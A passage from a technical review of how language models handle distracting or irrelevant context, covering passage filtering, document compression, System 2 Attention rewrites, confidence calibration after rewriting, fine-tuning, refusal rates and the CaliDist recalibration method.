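| StrategyQA | 65.6 | 52.7 → 65.6 | 59.6 → 66.2 |
| Bamboogle | 47.4 | 26.3 → 47.4 | 62.7 → 55.2 |
| Fermi | 27.7 | 13.8 → 27.7 | 25.6 → 27.4 |

The filter undid nearly all the damage from random passages by rejecting almost every one, but it often rejected good passages too. On 2WikiMQA, the top search result raised the score by 21.1 points without the filter and by only 7.0 with it. The estimated probability of entailment was below one third for 83% of those questions, even though the passages also made the model more accurate on that 83%.

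To find out why, Yoran and colleagues read 50 examples, 25 from each of two datasets, where the filter had given a low probability but the passage had led to a correct answer. In about half of them, the filter was wrong and the passage did support the answer. In at least a third of the rest, the answer didn't follow from the passage alone, perhaps because Llama had combined the passage with information from its training.

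A filter that expects one passage to contain the whole answer can discard passages the model may need. For example, *2WikiMQA* asks where Isabella of Bourbon's father died. A passage that only says who her father was doesn't answer the question, but the model may need it to find the passage that does. *Towards Adaptive Memory-Based Optimization for Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) filters text with two prompts. The first has a model label a chunk of text useful only if it contains a clear and unambiguous answer, and the second extracts helpful sentences. Applied strictly, the first prompt's test would discard the passage about Isabella's father before the second prompt could extract anything from it.

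*ECoRAG* (2025) uses a looser standard, based on how a sentence affects a model's answer. A sentence is strong evidence if the model can answer with it but not without it. Any other sentence is a distractor if it stops the model from using the strong evidence, and weak evidence if it doesn't. A harmless but irrelevant remark about sourdough would therefore count as weak evidence. The method uses these labels to train a separate compressor. This is less convenient than a prompt, but it doesn't depend on the answering model's own judgement.

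### Compressing retrieved documents

Most recent work on context rewriting deals with retrieved documents and usually aims to save tokens as well as remove distractors. The broadest comparison is in *Compression Is Not Evaluation-Neutral* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026). They compressed the documents for each question once and gave the same shortened text to every answering model. In the main test, 20 models answered 500 HotpotQA questions, each with ten paragraphs. RECOMP, a compressor trained on HotpotQA, selected sentences from the five paragraphs that best matched the question's keywords.

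Average accuracy rose by 7.4 points, the net result of large changes in both directions. Of all the answers, 19.1% went from wrong to right and about 12% went from right to wrong. Those losses were 35.7% of the answers that had been right with the full paragraphs.

The weakest model gained 23.8 points, while the strongest lost 0.2. Much of that difference follows from simple arithmetic. If a is a model's accuracy before compression, r the share of its wrong answers that compression corrects and d the share of its right answers that it spoils, then:

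change in accuracy = r(1 − a) − d × a

A more accurate model gives compression fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to spoil. The published averages imply that accuracy before compression (a) was about 33% and that compression corrected about 28% of wrong answers (r), with 36% of right answers spoiled (d). If r and d were the same for every model, compression would start to reduce accuracy once a passed about 44%, and the accuracy gap between the weakest and strongest models would shrink from 31.8 points to about 11. It actually shrank to 7.8, so the rates must differ somewhat between models, as Panthi and Abdelfattah also found in simulations.

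The test required answers to match the reference exactly, so some of these changes may reflect wording rather than understanding. If shorter documents lead a model to give shorter answers, its score can rise even if it already knew the answer.

RECOMP copies sentences. Panthi and Abdelfattah also tested summaries that a language model had written, which are closer to S2A.

| Questions | Answering models | Average change in accuracy |
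|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 10 | +18.4 |
| HotpotQA | 9 | +13.6 |
| LongMemEval | 15 | +4.2 |
| TriviaQA | 13 | −0.4 |
| NQ-Open | 20 | −1.9 |

The largest gains came on MuSiQue and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. About 90% of MuSiQue's paragraphs are distractors, so a summary can remove a lot of irrelevant text. But the gain on MuSiQue is probably overstated, because the summariser could use up to 20 paragraphs, while the models without a summary were given only the first eight. On TriviaQA and NQ-Open, summaries slightly lowered accuracy.

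Every model in these tests received the same summary, whereas in S2A each model writes its own. A weak model could therefore benefit from a rewrite that it might not have been able to produce. The weakest models gained most, but that doesn't show that their own rewrites would have helped them.

It's also unclear whether a model should summarise documents or copy sentences from them. *S2G-RAG* (2026), a system that searches for documents over several rounds, got better answers on HotpotQA by copying selected sentences than by having a language model summarise the documents. The summaries were also slightly longer, at 38% of the original length compared with 35% for the copied sentences. The better choice probably depends on the summariser and the documents, because a summary can blur a detail needed to answer the question and a copied sentence can be unclear without its context.

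Lee and colleagues are more pessimistic about having models manage their own context. They tried repeatedly revising the prompt, keeping notes in an external memory, and organising the context as a playbook. None of the three methods noticeably improved accuracy with distractors. The methods often removed only some of the irrelevant material and sometimes removed information the task needed. Lee and colleagues point out that the models managing the context were themselves exposed to the distractors. These methods are more elaborate than S2A, which rewrites each prompt from scratch, so their failure doesn't show that S2A would fail on the same tasks.

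### The cost of a second pass

S2A requires the model to write out all the context it keeps. If a 1,000-token prompt shrinks to 700 tokens and the answer takes 200, the model writes 900 tokens instead of 200. Models produce tokens one at a time but can read many at once, so the answer may take several times as long. Weston and Sukhbaatar suggest, but didn't test, having the model write only the parts to leave out, which for Mary's candy would be a single sentence. Summarizing retrieved documents has the same drawback. It often increases computation and delay even though it leaves less text to read, according to *EnComp* (2026).

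*AttnComp* (Luo, Cao and Luo, 2025) avoids the extra writing by using a model's attention weights to choose documents. It keeps the smallest set whose combined weight passes a threshold. If four documents had weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 and the threshold were 0.75, it would keep the first two. Accuracy was higher than with the full documents, and answers came faster. The accuracy gain is a little surprising, because S2A was designed to address unreliable attention, and AttnComp could keep a distractor that attracts a lot of attention. Attention may still be good enough to rank whole documents, even if it can't stop a distractor from affecting the answer once it is in the prompt.

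*Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (September 2026) describes a method in which the model writes tags to control which chunks of the context it can see, so it can hide text without copying it or losing it permanently. The model uses a "global" block to find the right chunk, a "focus" block to extract exact values from it, and a "local" block, in which the chunks are hidden, to decide on an answer. If it then finds a value missing, it can go back and open another chunk, which S2A's second step can't do. But the model has to notice the gap, and the instructions describe skipping the focus block and guessing from memory as the most common failure.

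## Whether confidence recovers when the context is rewritten

Weston and Sukhbaatar graded S2A on accuracy, quality and objectivity, but they report no measure of how sure the model was of its answers. A simple argument suggests that rewriting should repair confidence anyway:

1. The rewrite is the same as the clean prompt.
2. A model's confidence depends only on the prompt it receives.
3. On clean prompts, the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

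If all three premises are true, a model that answers from a rewritten context must be well calibrated. There is no such argument for instructions and demonstrations, which leave the distractor in the prompt.

The first two premises are enough to imply that confidence returns to its level on the clean prompt. The third adds that confidence on the clean prompt was trustworthy. The conclusion is hard to dispute when a rewrite matches the clean prompt word for word, because a model with no randomness in its output gives the same prompt the same answer and the same confidence, and so satisfies noise invariance exactly.

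Some evidence also suggests that models are less confident without the extra text. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) interrupted a model partway through its solutions and asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 99. The model nearly always answered 98 or 99, but it answered 99 significantly less often with the ordinary context than with any of the altered ones. These ratings weren't compared with accuracy, so the lower confidence wasn't necessarily better. Token probabilities may also move in the opposite direction, as Lee and colleagues found with hard negatives. The argument is only that confidence returns to its clean value, so it covers both cases.

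### Rewrites that differ from the clean prompt

S2A "certainly does not always succeed", as Weston and Sukhbaatar write, and even a good rewrite may differ from the clean prompt. One of their trivia questions asks which American actor also performs with the band Dogstar. S2A kept that sentence as context but shortened the question to "Who performs with the band Dogstar?", which has more than one correct answer. The model still answered Keanu Reeves, but its confidence in that answer could reasonably have risen or fallen.

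Rewriting does more damage when the distractor survives, and the surviving distractors are unlikely to be a random selection. In the earlier example of 100 questions, distractors caused the model to lose 20 right answers. If the model missed ten distractors at random when rewriting, about two of those 20 answers would stay wrong. But if the ten it missed were all ones that mislead it when it answers, all ten answers could stay wrong.

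Rewriting the context can also remove information the answer depends on. *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2025) compared six ways of shortening prompts and found that all of them made models hallucinate more, and that lost information was a primary cause. Some of these methods leave ungrammatical fragments, so S2A may do better. Still, the result suggests that a model missing a fact will often make something up instead of pointing out the gap, which harms calibration as well as accuracy.

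### What the second step cannot see

S2A makes the second premise true by design, because the answering step receives only the rewrite. A distractor that is gone can't inflate the model's confidence. But the model also can't lower its confidence because the rewrite may have left something out. When it states 90%, that is its confidence given the rewrite, while the user wants to know the chance that the answer to the original question is right:

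P(right) = P(good rewrite) × P(right | good rewrite) + P(bad rewrite) × P(right | bad rewrite)

The model can detect some bad rewrites from the text alone. If the rewrite of Mary's candy problem left out that Megan has 5 pieces, the problem would have no numerical answer, and the model could report that. If it instead left out the 10 pieces that Mary adds, the problem would still look complete. High confidence in 15 would be reasonable given the rewritten text, so better self-assessment wouldn't help.

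Models also seem to overlook gaps in the prompt that they could notice. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, tested questions that take three steps to answer, with one supporting paragraph for each step. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave, before answering, to answering now instead of seeking more information. On questions where each step depends on the one before, they replaced the third paragraph with a distractor. The model's average confidence was 0.71, but only 6% of its answers were right. Fine-tuning lowered average confidence to 0.16, so the prompt did contain enough information to reveal the gap.

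In one of their medical cases, a two-day-old boy is vomiting and has a swollen abdomen. The correct diagnosis is Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. Given the history and an X-ray, Qwen3.5-9B got the diagnosis right in four of ten attempts, with a confidence of 0.99. Given the biopsy result as well, it was right all ten times, with a confidence of 1.00. A careless summary that left out the biopsy would therefore make the model wrong in six of ten attempts, but hardly change its confidence.

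Li and colleagues also had models state the probability that they could answer correctly, which is not quite the same as verbal confidence in a finished answer. For Kimi K2.6, changes in this stated probability as evidence was added correlated with changes in the model's success rate at only 0.25 to 0.41, depending on the dataset.

### When the clean prompt is no better

The third premise is false for the small models that Liu and colleagues tested, which were somewhat miscalibrated even when the only passage in the prompt was a supporting one. A different measure of confidence may not solve this. None of the uncertainty measures that Soudani and colleagues examined satisfied all five of their axioms, and most violated three.

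The premise fails much more badly when a search returns nothing useful. A perfect rewrite then deletes every passage, so the model has to answer from memory. The table compares Llama-3.1-8B's stated confidence in two experiments by Liu and colleagues, one with only irrelevant passages and one with no passages.

| Dataset | ECE: irrelevant passages | ECE: no passages | AUROC: irrelevant passages | AUROC: no passages |
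|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 0.345 | 0.200 | 0.554 | 0.524 |
| HotpotQA | 0.227 | 0.640 | 0.772 | 0.636 |
| Natural Questions | 0.293 | 0.515 | 0.776 | 0.666 |
| Bamboogle | 0.225 | 0.796 | 0.851 | 0.523 |
| Average | 0.273 | 0.538 | 0.738 | 0.587 |

If restoring calibration means matching the clean prompt, restoring it would nearly double Llama's ECE. The other three models were no better calibrated when answering from memory, with average ECEs of 0.563 to 0.682.

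The experiment without passages asked for an answer straight away, while the other seems to have asked for step-by-step analysis first. This difference in prompts is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the same change moved Llama's ECE by only about 0.05 when the model was given ordinary keyword search results.

Useless passages may signal to the model that the search has failed, making it less confident in its answer or leading it to decline to give one. The bare question provides no such signal. This explanation is untested, but if it is correct, a rewriter that finds nothing relevant should note that in the rewrite. S2A's instructions don't include this step.

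### One hundred rewritten prompts

Suppose a model rewrites the 100 distracted prompts from the earlier example. Without a remedy, it got 70 right and stated 90% confidence every time. Of the rewrites, 80 are good, ten keep the distractor, and ten delete a needed fact. The second column of numbers shows one plausible way to divide the original 70 right answers among these three groups.

| Rewrite | Questions | Right before | Right after | Confidence after |
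|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 80 | 58 | 72 | 0.9 |
| Keeps the distractor | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Deletes a needed fact | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0.8 |
| All | 100 | 70 | 77 | 0.89 on average |

The ECE falls from 0.20 to 0.12, and the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.18. Nearly all of the improvement in ECE comes from the seven extra right answers rather than from a change in confidence. With the new answers and the old 90% confidence, the ECE would be 0.13.

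The ten rewrites that lost a fact account for 0.08 of the remaining 0.12. Seven of those questions had correct answers before, so the rewriting created some of the worst errors. These errors may also be harder to spot. A solution that adds Max's books to Mary's candy looks odd, but one that calculates 3 × 5 = 15 looks fine unless the reader checks the original problem.

The AUROC rises from 0.5 to 0.72, higher than on the clean prompt, but only because the example assigns 80% confidence to exactly the ten answers where a fact is missing, all of which are wrong. If those answers also had 90% confidence, the AUROC would be 0.5 again. Real confidence varies for many other reasons, so a 10-point drop would rarely stand out this clearly.

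### Carrying doubt about the rewrite into the answer

One way to account for bad rewrites is to produce several, answer from each, and average the confidence:

confidence in answer y = (1/K) × Σₖ cₖ(y)

Here K is the number of rewrites, and cₖ(y) is the model's confidence in y if it answers y from rewrite k, or 0 if it gives a different answer. Suppose the model answers 25 with 90% confidence from four of five rewrites of Mary's problem. The fifth rewrite omits the extra 10 pieces, and from it the model answers 15 with 80% confidence. The confidence in 25 is then 4 × 0.9 ÷ 5 = 72%.

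This catches errors that occur in only some rewrites. It doesn't help when every rewrite keeps the same distractor or drops the same fact, which can easily happen if the model misunderstands what is relevant. It also takes five times as much compute as ordinary S2A.

It matters that dissenting answers count as zero confidence. Liu and colleagues tried a method that asks the same question three times and averages the confidence only over the runs that gave the most common answer. If two runs say 25 at 90% and one says 15, the reported confidence is still 90%. Compared with a single answer to the plain prompt, this method had the same average ECE for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (0.407) and a higher one for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (0.462, up from 0.437). Using the share of runs that agree as the confidence gave much lower ECEs for these two models, 0.190 and 0.170. The two methods were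 about equal for Llama-3.1-8B, and the share did worse for Qwen2.5-7B. All these runs used one fixed prompt, so they don't test disagreement between rewrites.

Another check is to answer from both the original context and the rewrite, and lower the confidence if the answers differ. But a successful rewrite can also change the answer. In the example of 100 questions, suppose the good rewrites correct 14 answers and change no others, deleting a fact always changes the answer, and leaving a distractor in never does. Then 24 answers change, of which 14 are right, and 76 stay the same, of which 63 are right. Changed answers are less likely to be right (58% against 83%), but most of the answers given lower confidence would be ones that the rewrite had corrected. Used as a confidence score, agreement between the two answers would have an AUROC of 0.63.

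Jawad and Caragea also treat a changed answer as a warning sign, but they add distractors to the prompt instead of removing them. A change in their test shows a weakness in the model, whereas a change after a rewrite may correct the answer.

An unchanged answer is weak evidence that the rewritten context kept the relevant information. Lei and Liu (2026), in *SELD*, describe an American travel guide that loses the sentence "Drive on the right" when it is compressed. Asked which side of the road cars drive on, one model still answers "the right" because that is its default. Another model, given the same shortened guide, defaults to "the left".

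Lei and Liu tested how well answer agreement detects such losses. When compression turned a good answer into a bad one, agreement detected the change with an AUROC of about 0.97. When the evidence was gone but the answer stayed the same, agreement was by definition no better than chance. They also gave models three versions of a context: the original, a shortened one without enough information to answer the question, and an equally short one with enough. When all three led to the same answer, that answer was right only 15–29% of the time.

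They propose comparing the scores that the model gives to every possible first word of its answer, before and after compression:

SELD = 1 − ρ

Here ρ is the correlation between the two sets of scores. The measure was tested on pairs of shortened contexts, one missing a key sentence and the other missing an equally long but unimportant one, where neither cut changed the answer. It identified the context missing the key sentence 83% of the time, where chance is 50%. It requires access to the model's scores, which many commercial services don't provide. It might also raise false alarms after S2A, since removing a distractor that strongly influenced the model should shift the scores as well. The test doesn't show whether this happens, because its unimportant sentences were not chosen to be distracting.

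The remaining option is for the rewriter to report its own doubt. If it gives a probability r that the rewrite is good, the final confidence can be:

confidence = r × c + (1 − r) × b

Here c is the model's stated confidence when it answers from the rewrite, and b is the chance of being right after a bad rewrite. In the example, 80% of rewrites are good, and the model is right on 5 of the 20 bad ones. With r = 0.8, c = 0.9 and b = 0.25, the result is 0.77, which matches the accuracy. If the rewriter reported 80% every time and c were always 0.9, the ECE would be 0 and the AUROC 0.5, as with remedy B. To help a reader find errors, the rewriter has to report more doubt about bad rewrites than about good ones. It may do so when it was uncertain about a sentence, but not when it confidently deleted something important.

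Some filters already estimate this uncertainty and then discard it. In *ReAG* (2025), a system that answers questions about images, one model estimates the probability that each retrieved passage is useful and keeps those above a threshold. The answering model receives the remaining passages without their probabilities, so a passage that barely passed looks the same as one that passed easily.

Passing on these probabilities would help only if they are accurate. *Post-Calibration Reliability Reranking of Relevance Decisions via Label-wise Monotone Projection* (2026) reports ECEs of 0.183 and 0.292 for relevance judgements on two search datasets. Dividing the model's raw scores by a constant fitted to labelled examples reduced these to 0.013 and 0.070. But judgements about single passages still need to be combined, even if they are well calibrated. If a rewrite depends on ten independent decisions,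 each with a 97% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 74%.

### Measurements after filtering, compression or reranking

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to report the ECE or AUROC of a model's answers both before and after filtering, compressing or reranking its context. Lei and Liu's AUROC measures how well a check detects lost answers, and Li and colleagues themselves chose which evidence to remove instead of having a rewriter choose.

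*Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) tested reranking with five models. A search picked up to 128 chunks of text, then a second model rescored them and passed on 8 to 24. Reranking improved F1 scores in several cases, but F1 measures how much an answer's words overlap with the reference answer, not how confident the model is.

*Compression-Aware Abstention* (2026) comes a little closer, because it trains a model to refuse when compression has removed the evidence, and a refusal is a crude signal of low confidence. The paper compresses the model's stored internal representation of the context, not the text. In one test with 69 questions that the model should have answered, it refused 10% and got 27% of the rest wrong, so the fact that it answered was only weak evidence that the answer was right.

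Liu and colleagues added two irrelevant passages to a supporting one, and their results give the best available estimate of what a perfect filter could do. Removing the irrelevant passages would bring Llama's ECE from about 0.16 back to 0.09, and its AUROC would recover too. A real rewriter would make mistakes and probably achieve less. Running the same prompts through S2A and asking for a confidence score at the second step would show how much less. The results would be more informative if they were split by whether the rewrite kept the fact that the answer depends on.

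## What training and outside recalibration add

The three prompting remedies leave the model unchanged, while fine-tuning trains it further on chosen examples. In the one direct comparison, fine-tuning improved both the level and the ranking of stated confidence, whereas the same rules in a prompt had mostly improved only the level. A formula fitted to questions with known answers can also correct the model's confidence afterwards, without changing the model.

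### Training on the three rules

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the same four small models to follow the rules in their noise-aware prompt. The trained models still receive those rules with every question, in almost the same words, so any advantage over the prompted models comes from the training.

The training examples were the models' own responses. Liu and colleagues took questions from HotpotQA and paired each with three passages in one of three mixtures: a supporting passage with at least one counterfactual passage, a supporting passage with unhelpful ones, or only unhelpful ones. Each model answered every question 16 times with some randomness, which gave 96,000 responses per model. A series of filters then removed most of them. The table shows what remained for Llama-3.1-8B.

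| Filter | Responses left |
|---|---|
| None | 96,000 |
| Readable answer, confidence and passage labels | 78,200 |
| Passages sorted correctly | 35,255 |
| Reasoning applies the rules | 28,790 |
| Best response to each question | 4,895 |
| Question has a usable response from all four models | 2,801 |
| Balanced mixtures of passages | 1,945 |

The filter picks the response with the smallest squared difference between confidence and correctness. This relies on hindsight, which makes it an odd way to teach calibration. Suppose a model gets a question right in 4 of 16 attempts and never states less than 60% confidence. Its calibrated confidence would be 25%, but the filter will always pick the most confident correct answer. The selected examples therefore push confidence towards 0% or 100%, which may teach a model to separate easy questions from hard ones better than it teaches the right level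 of confidence.

The next table gives average ECE and then AUROC on the three-passage test. For comparison, the middle column shows models that Liu and colleagues trained on the same answers and confidences without the reasoning.

| Model | Noise-aware prompt only | Trained without reasoning | Trained on full responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.314, 0.667 | 0.353, 0.686 | 0.266, 0.751 |
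| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.323, 0.697 | 0.315, 0.722 | 0.264, 0.768 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.373, 0.615 | 0.440, 0.603 | 0.311, 0.679 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.388, 0.571 | 0.517, 0.573 | 0.344, 0.723 |

Compared with the prompt alone, full training lowered ECE by 0.04 to 0.06 and raised AUROC by 0.06 to 0.15. The prompt accounted for between a third and two thirds of the total fall in ECE, but its main failing was that it worsened ranking in three of the four models. After training, all four ranked their answers better than they had with the plain prompt. Training also made the models' judgements of the passages about 5–10% more accurate, which probably helped, though Liu and colleagues caution that this may not be the only cause.

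Accuracy changed little or fell, so the lower ECE must come mainly from changes in confidence. Compared with the plain prompt, Llama lost about 5 points of accuracy and the other three models gained 1.2 to 1.7. If Llama was overconfident at every confidence level before training, its average confidence must have dropped by roughly 20 points for its ECE to fall from 0.411 to 0.266 despite the lower accuracy. Remedy A, by contrast, improves the answers and leaves confidence unchanged.

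Llama had answered the question about Maggie's alien father wrongly at 80% confidence. The trained model detected that the passages conflicted, relied on its own knowledge instead, and answered "Xenon Prime" at 10% confidence. That answer is also wrong, and the planet appears in none of the passages, but the low confidence gives the user a reason to check it.

Even after training, every model's ECE was at least 0.26 on this test, so their confidence was still far from trustworthy. Results varied more with real search passages. With passages retrieved by Contriever, the trained Llama reached an ECE of 0.193 and an AUROC of 0.812, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B did worse, at 0.415 and 0.640.

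A breakdown by rule roughly indicates how much of the gain concerns distractors rather than false passages. Liu and colleagues started from the plain-prompt responses and swapped in the trained model's responses for one kind of question at a time. Llama's ECE fell by 0.075 when they did this for questions with conflicting passages, by 0.064 for questions with no useful passage, and by only 0.034 for questions with one useful passage among unhelpful ones. The order differs for Qwen2.5-7B, but the reduction was again smallest for questions with one useful passage, at 0.020. Those questions are the closest to an ordinary prompt with a distractor. The reduction may have been small because there was less to correct, since two irrelevant passages beside a supporting one had raised the untrained Llama's ECE only to about 0.16.

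Training without the reasoning helped Llama, improved ECE but not AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B, and left the DeepSeek models worse on both measures than the plain prompt did. Liu and colleagues conclude that the gains come from reasoning about noise and not from copying confidence labels. The comparison doesn't quite establish this, because it removes all the written reasoning, including the parts unrelated to noise. Removing it would probably hurt models built to reason at length, whatever the topic. A fairer test would be to train on ordinary step-by-step solutions that never mention the rules.

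For the DeepSeek models, measuring confidence as the share of repeated runs that gave the same answer required no training and still produced a much lower ECE than training did. AUROC was about 0.71 for both models, similar to what training achieved.

### Refusing to answer

A model can also respond to useless documents by declining to answer. Refusal is a yes-or-no decision that depends on the model's caution as well as its confidence. One model may refuse whenever it is less than 80% sure while another answers at 20%, and both could be perfectly calibrated. A refusal also contains no answer to mark right or wrong, so a study that leaves refusals out can make a model look better calibrated just because it skipped the questions it would have missed.

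Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, measured refusals separately. They first asked each question without documents, several times over, to find out whether the model knew the answer. Then they added documents and counted how often it refused a question it should have been able to answer:

over-refusal rate = known questions refused / all known questions

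The unhelpful documents were search results chosen for their similarity to the question, so they were harder to dismiss than unrelated passages. Without documents, Qwen2.5-7B refused none of the questions it knew and got 22% of them wrong. With ten unhelpful documents, it refused 36%, got 50% wrong, and answered about 14% correctly.

Zhou and colleagues then tried two kinds of fine-tuning. R-tuning trains a model to respond "I don't know" to questions it previously got wrong. In-context fine-tuning also adds documents to the training prompts. In one version, all the documents are unhelpful, and the target is the correct answer if the model could already give it and a refusal otherwise. In two other versions, the prompts contain helpful documents, alone or mixed with unhelpful ones, and the target is always the correct answer.

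The table shows Qwen2.5-7B with ten unhelpful documents. Overall accuracy counts both correct answers and justified refusals.

| Training | Known questions refused | Known questions answered wrongly | Overall accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 50.0% | 29.0% | 0.325 |
| R-tuning | 67.8% | 18.4% | 45.7% | 0.408 |
| In-context, unhelpful documents | 27.0% | 15.8% | 62.0% | 0.216 |
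| In-context, helpful documents | 0% | 34.2% | 40.0% | 0.204 |
| In-context, both kinds | 0% | 30.9% | 43.0% | 0.189 |

R-tuning nearly doubled over-refusal and gave the worst Brier score. In-context fine-tuning reduced over-refusal in every version, but the best Brier score went to a model that never refused and answered 57% of all questions incorrectly. The model with by far the highest overall accuracy had a slightly worse Brier score than that one. These results suggest that learning when to refuse is a different skill from learning how confident to be. The small differences between Brier scores shouldn't carry much weight, though, because the overall score also has to account for refusals, and these models refuse at very different rates.

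Training a model to resist bad documents can also make it worse at using good ones. When one of the ten documents was helpful, the untrained model had an overall accuracy of 86.3% and a Brier score of 0.079. The model trained on unhelpful documents did worse, at 78.7% and 0.164, and still refused 17% of the questions it knew. Having one helpful document improved the untrained model's results more than any of the training did when all ten documents were useless.

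Zhou and colleagues also tested a rule applied outside the model, which measures how much the model's sampled answers disagree, once without the documents and once with them. Thresholds tuned on separate questions then determine whether to use the answer from memory or the one based on the documents, and whether to refuse. With ten unhelpful documents, this raised the untrained model's overall accuracy from 29.0% to 52.3% and lowered over-refusal from 35.5% to 28.2%. Refusing whenever uncertainty was high, without comparing the two sets of answers, gave 43.7% accuracy but 77.0% over-refusal.

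The comparison works because removing all the documents leaves a clean prompt that the rule can fall back on. It would be of little use for a maths problem that contains an irrelevant sentence, because removing the whole context would also remove the problem.

### Using distraction to correct confidence

Jawad and Caragea's method, CaliDist, adds distractors to a prompt and lowers the model's original confidence if its responses are unstable, without changing the original answer. They based the method on a correlation they found in four models. Accuracy was high, often above 80–90%, on questions where distractors rarely changed the answer, and it dropped sharply as the answers became less stable.

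The method combines the two measures described earlier, prediction instability (μ, the confidence-weighted share of changed answers) and confidence instability (δ, the shift in average confidence), into a reliability score:

λ = (1 − μ) / (δ + ε)

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. After rescaling λ to a range from 0 to 10, the method multiplies the original confidence, p, by a number between 0 and 1:

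new confidence = p × 1 / (1 + exp(−β(λ − α)))

The constants α and β set where the penalty begins and how steep it is. Jawad and Caragea choose them by trying 10,000 combinations on 200 labelled examples and keeping the pair with the best Brier score.

The paper's example uses α = 2 and β = 1 and leaves out the rescaling. If a model starts at 90% confidence and almost always changes its answer (μ = 0.95, δ = 0.05), λ is 1 and the new confidence is 24%. If it rarely changes its answer but its average confidence drops to 40% (μ = 0.1, δ = 0.5), λ is 1.8 and the new confidence is 41%.

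The formula can fail when δ is close to zero. Suppose a model states 90%, then changes its answer on half of the distracted prompts but still states 90% every time. Its μ is 0.45 and its δ is 0, so λ becomes very large and the confidence stays at about 90%. CaliDist is supposed to catch models like this, which are easily swayed but never become less confident.

Even so, the reported gains are large. Average ECE fell from 23% to 7% across seven classification benchmarks and six models, although the two commercial models were tested on only three of the benchmarks. The next table gives averages for the version that adds a false assertion, such as "An expert says the answer is" followed by a wrong option.

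| Model | ECE from token probabilities | ECE from stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.152 → 0.044 | 0.180 → 0.100 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.263 → 0.038 | 0.148 → 0.070 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.162 → 0.043 | 0.186 → 0.118 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.351 → 0.046 | 0.229 → 0.136 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.206 → 0.036 | 0.119 → 0.122 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.175 → 0.043 | 0.127 → 0.130 |

CaliDist worked very well on token probabilities, about half as well on the stated confidence of the open models, and not at all on the stated confidence of the commercial ones. This may be partly because models tend to state the same few round numbers, so δ will often be exactly zero. The method also can't help an underconfident model, because it can only lower confidence.

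Much of the fall in ECE probably comes from the 200 labelled examples rather than from the distractors. Any method that fits an overconfident model's confidence to known results will lower its ECE, as remedy B does. Jawad and Caragea compared CaliDist with two standard methods of this kind, which used the same number of examples but no distractors. On PPDB, a paraphrase recognition task, these methods lowered Llama's ECE from 0.135 to 0.037 and 0.043. CaliDist reached 0.025 in that comparison, but 0.070 in the main results for the same task.

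The distractors add information about individual questions, which a general correction can't provide. On four datasets, CaliDist raised Qwen3's AUROC by 0.04 to 0.10, for example from 0.606 to 0.707 on a test of sorting questions by topic.

CaliDist needs extra calls to the model, at least one for each answer option the model didn't choose. A question with ten options takes nine more calls, which is fewer than the 15 samples Jawad and Caragea used for self-consistency. Self-consistency also had a much higher ECE than CaliDist on most of the classification tasks. On GSM8K maths problems, CaliDist's advantage largely disappeared. It gave Llama a slightly lower ECE than self-consistency (0.055 against 0.061) but a much worse Brier score (0.141 against 0.078), probably in part because self-consistency's majority vote also corrects some answers.

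Most of the added material is misleading rather than irrelevant, so CaliDist mainly tests whether a false hint changes the model's answer. The prompts instruct the model to rely on its own reasoning instead of the hint, much like instructed prompting, but the hints still change enough answers to be informative. It is unclear whether an irrelevant sentence would be as informative, since it doesn't suggest a particular wrong answer.

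Jawad and Caragea also started from clean prompts. A prompt that already contains a distractor is a harder case, because the original answer may be wrong for a reason that further distractors don't affect. If a model has wrongly subtracted Oliver's five small kiwis and answered 185 with high confidence, a false hint may not change its answer, and its confidence will stay high.

### Training on distractors directly

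Training can try to prevent distraction rather than correct confidence. For *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built GSM-DC, a set of artificial maths problems in which they control the exact number of distractors. Each problem is a network of quantities, only some of which are needed to find the answer. In a simple one, the Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets, Science Park has one more Zion Market than that, and the question is how many Zion Markets Science Park has. The answer is 4. A distractor adds a quantity that isn't needed, such as the number of Zion Markets on the Engineering Campus.

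Because the correct path is known, a program can check every step of a solution. Step accuracy counts a solution as right only if every step is right. On five-step problems, GPT-4.1's step accuracy fell from 26% with one distractor to 2% with fifteen, even though the prompt included five solved examples and an explanation of how the quantities depend on one another. Final-answer accuracy fell less, so some of this drop comes from solutions that contained a wrong step but still reached the right answer.

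Yang and colleagues then trained Meta's small Llama 3.2 1B on 30,000 problems with different amounts of distraction. The table shows step accuracy on new problems, first for lengths like those in training (up to 15 steps), then for longer ones (16 to 22 steps).

| Distractors in training | Clean test | Distracted test | Clean test, longer | Distracted test, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | 35.9 | 17.1 | 13.2 |
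| Few | 67.3 | 64.8 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Medium | 69.4 | 65.8 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Many | 82.3 | 78.0 | 19.9 | 18.6 |
| Mixed | 78.1 | 73.2 | 15.6 | 15.3 |

Training on GSM-DC problems with many distractors recovered about 91% of the accuracy lost to distraction and did not reduce accuracy on clean problems. On GSM-IC, the best combination of an example and an instruction recovered about a third. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because GSM-DC problems all come from the same templates, and a model trained on thousands of them can learn what a distractor looks like there. The experiment doesn't show that this training would help with other kinds of distractors, such as an irrelevant sentence about Claire's father.

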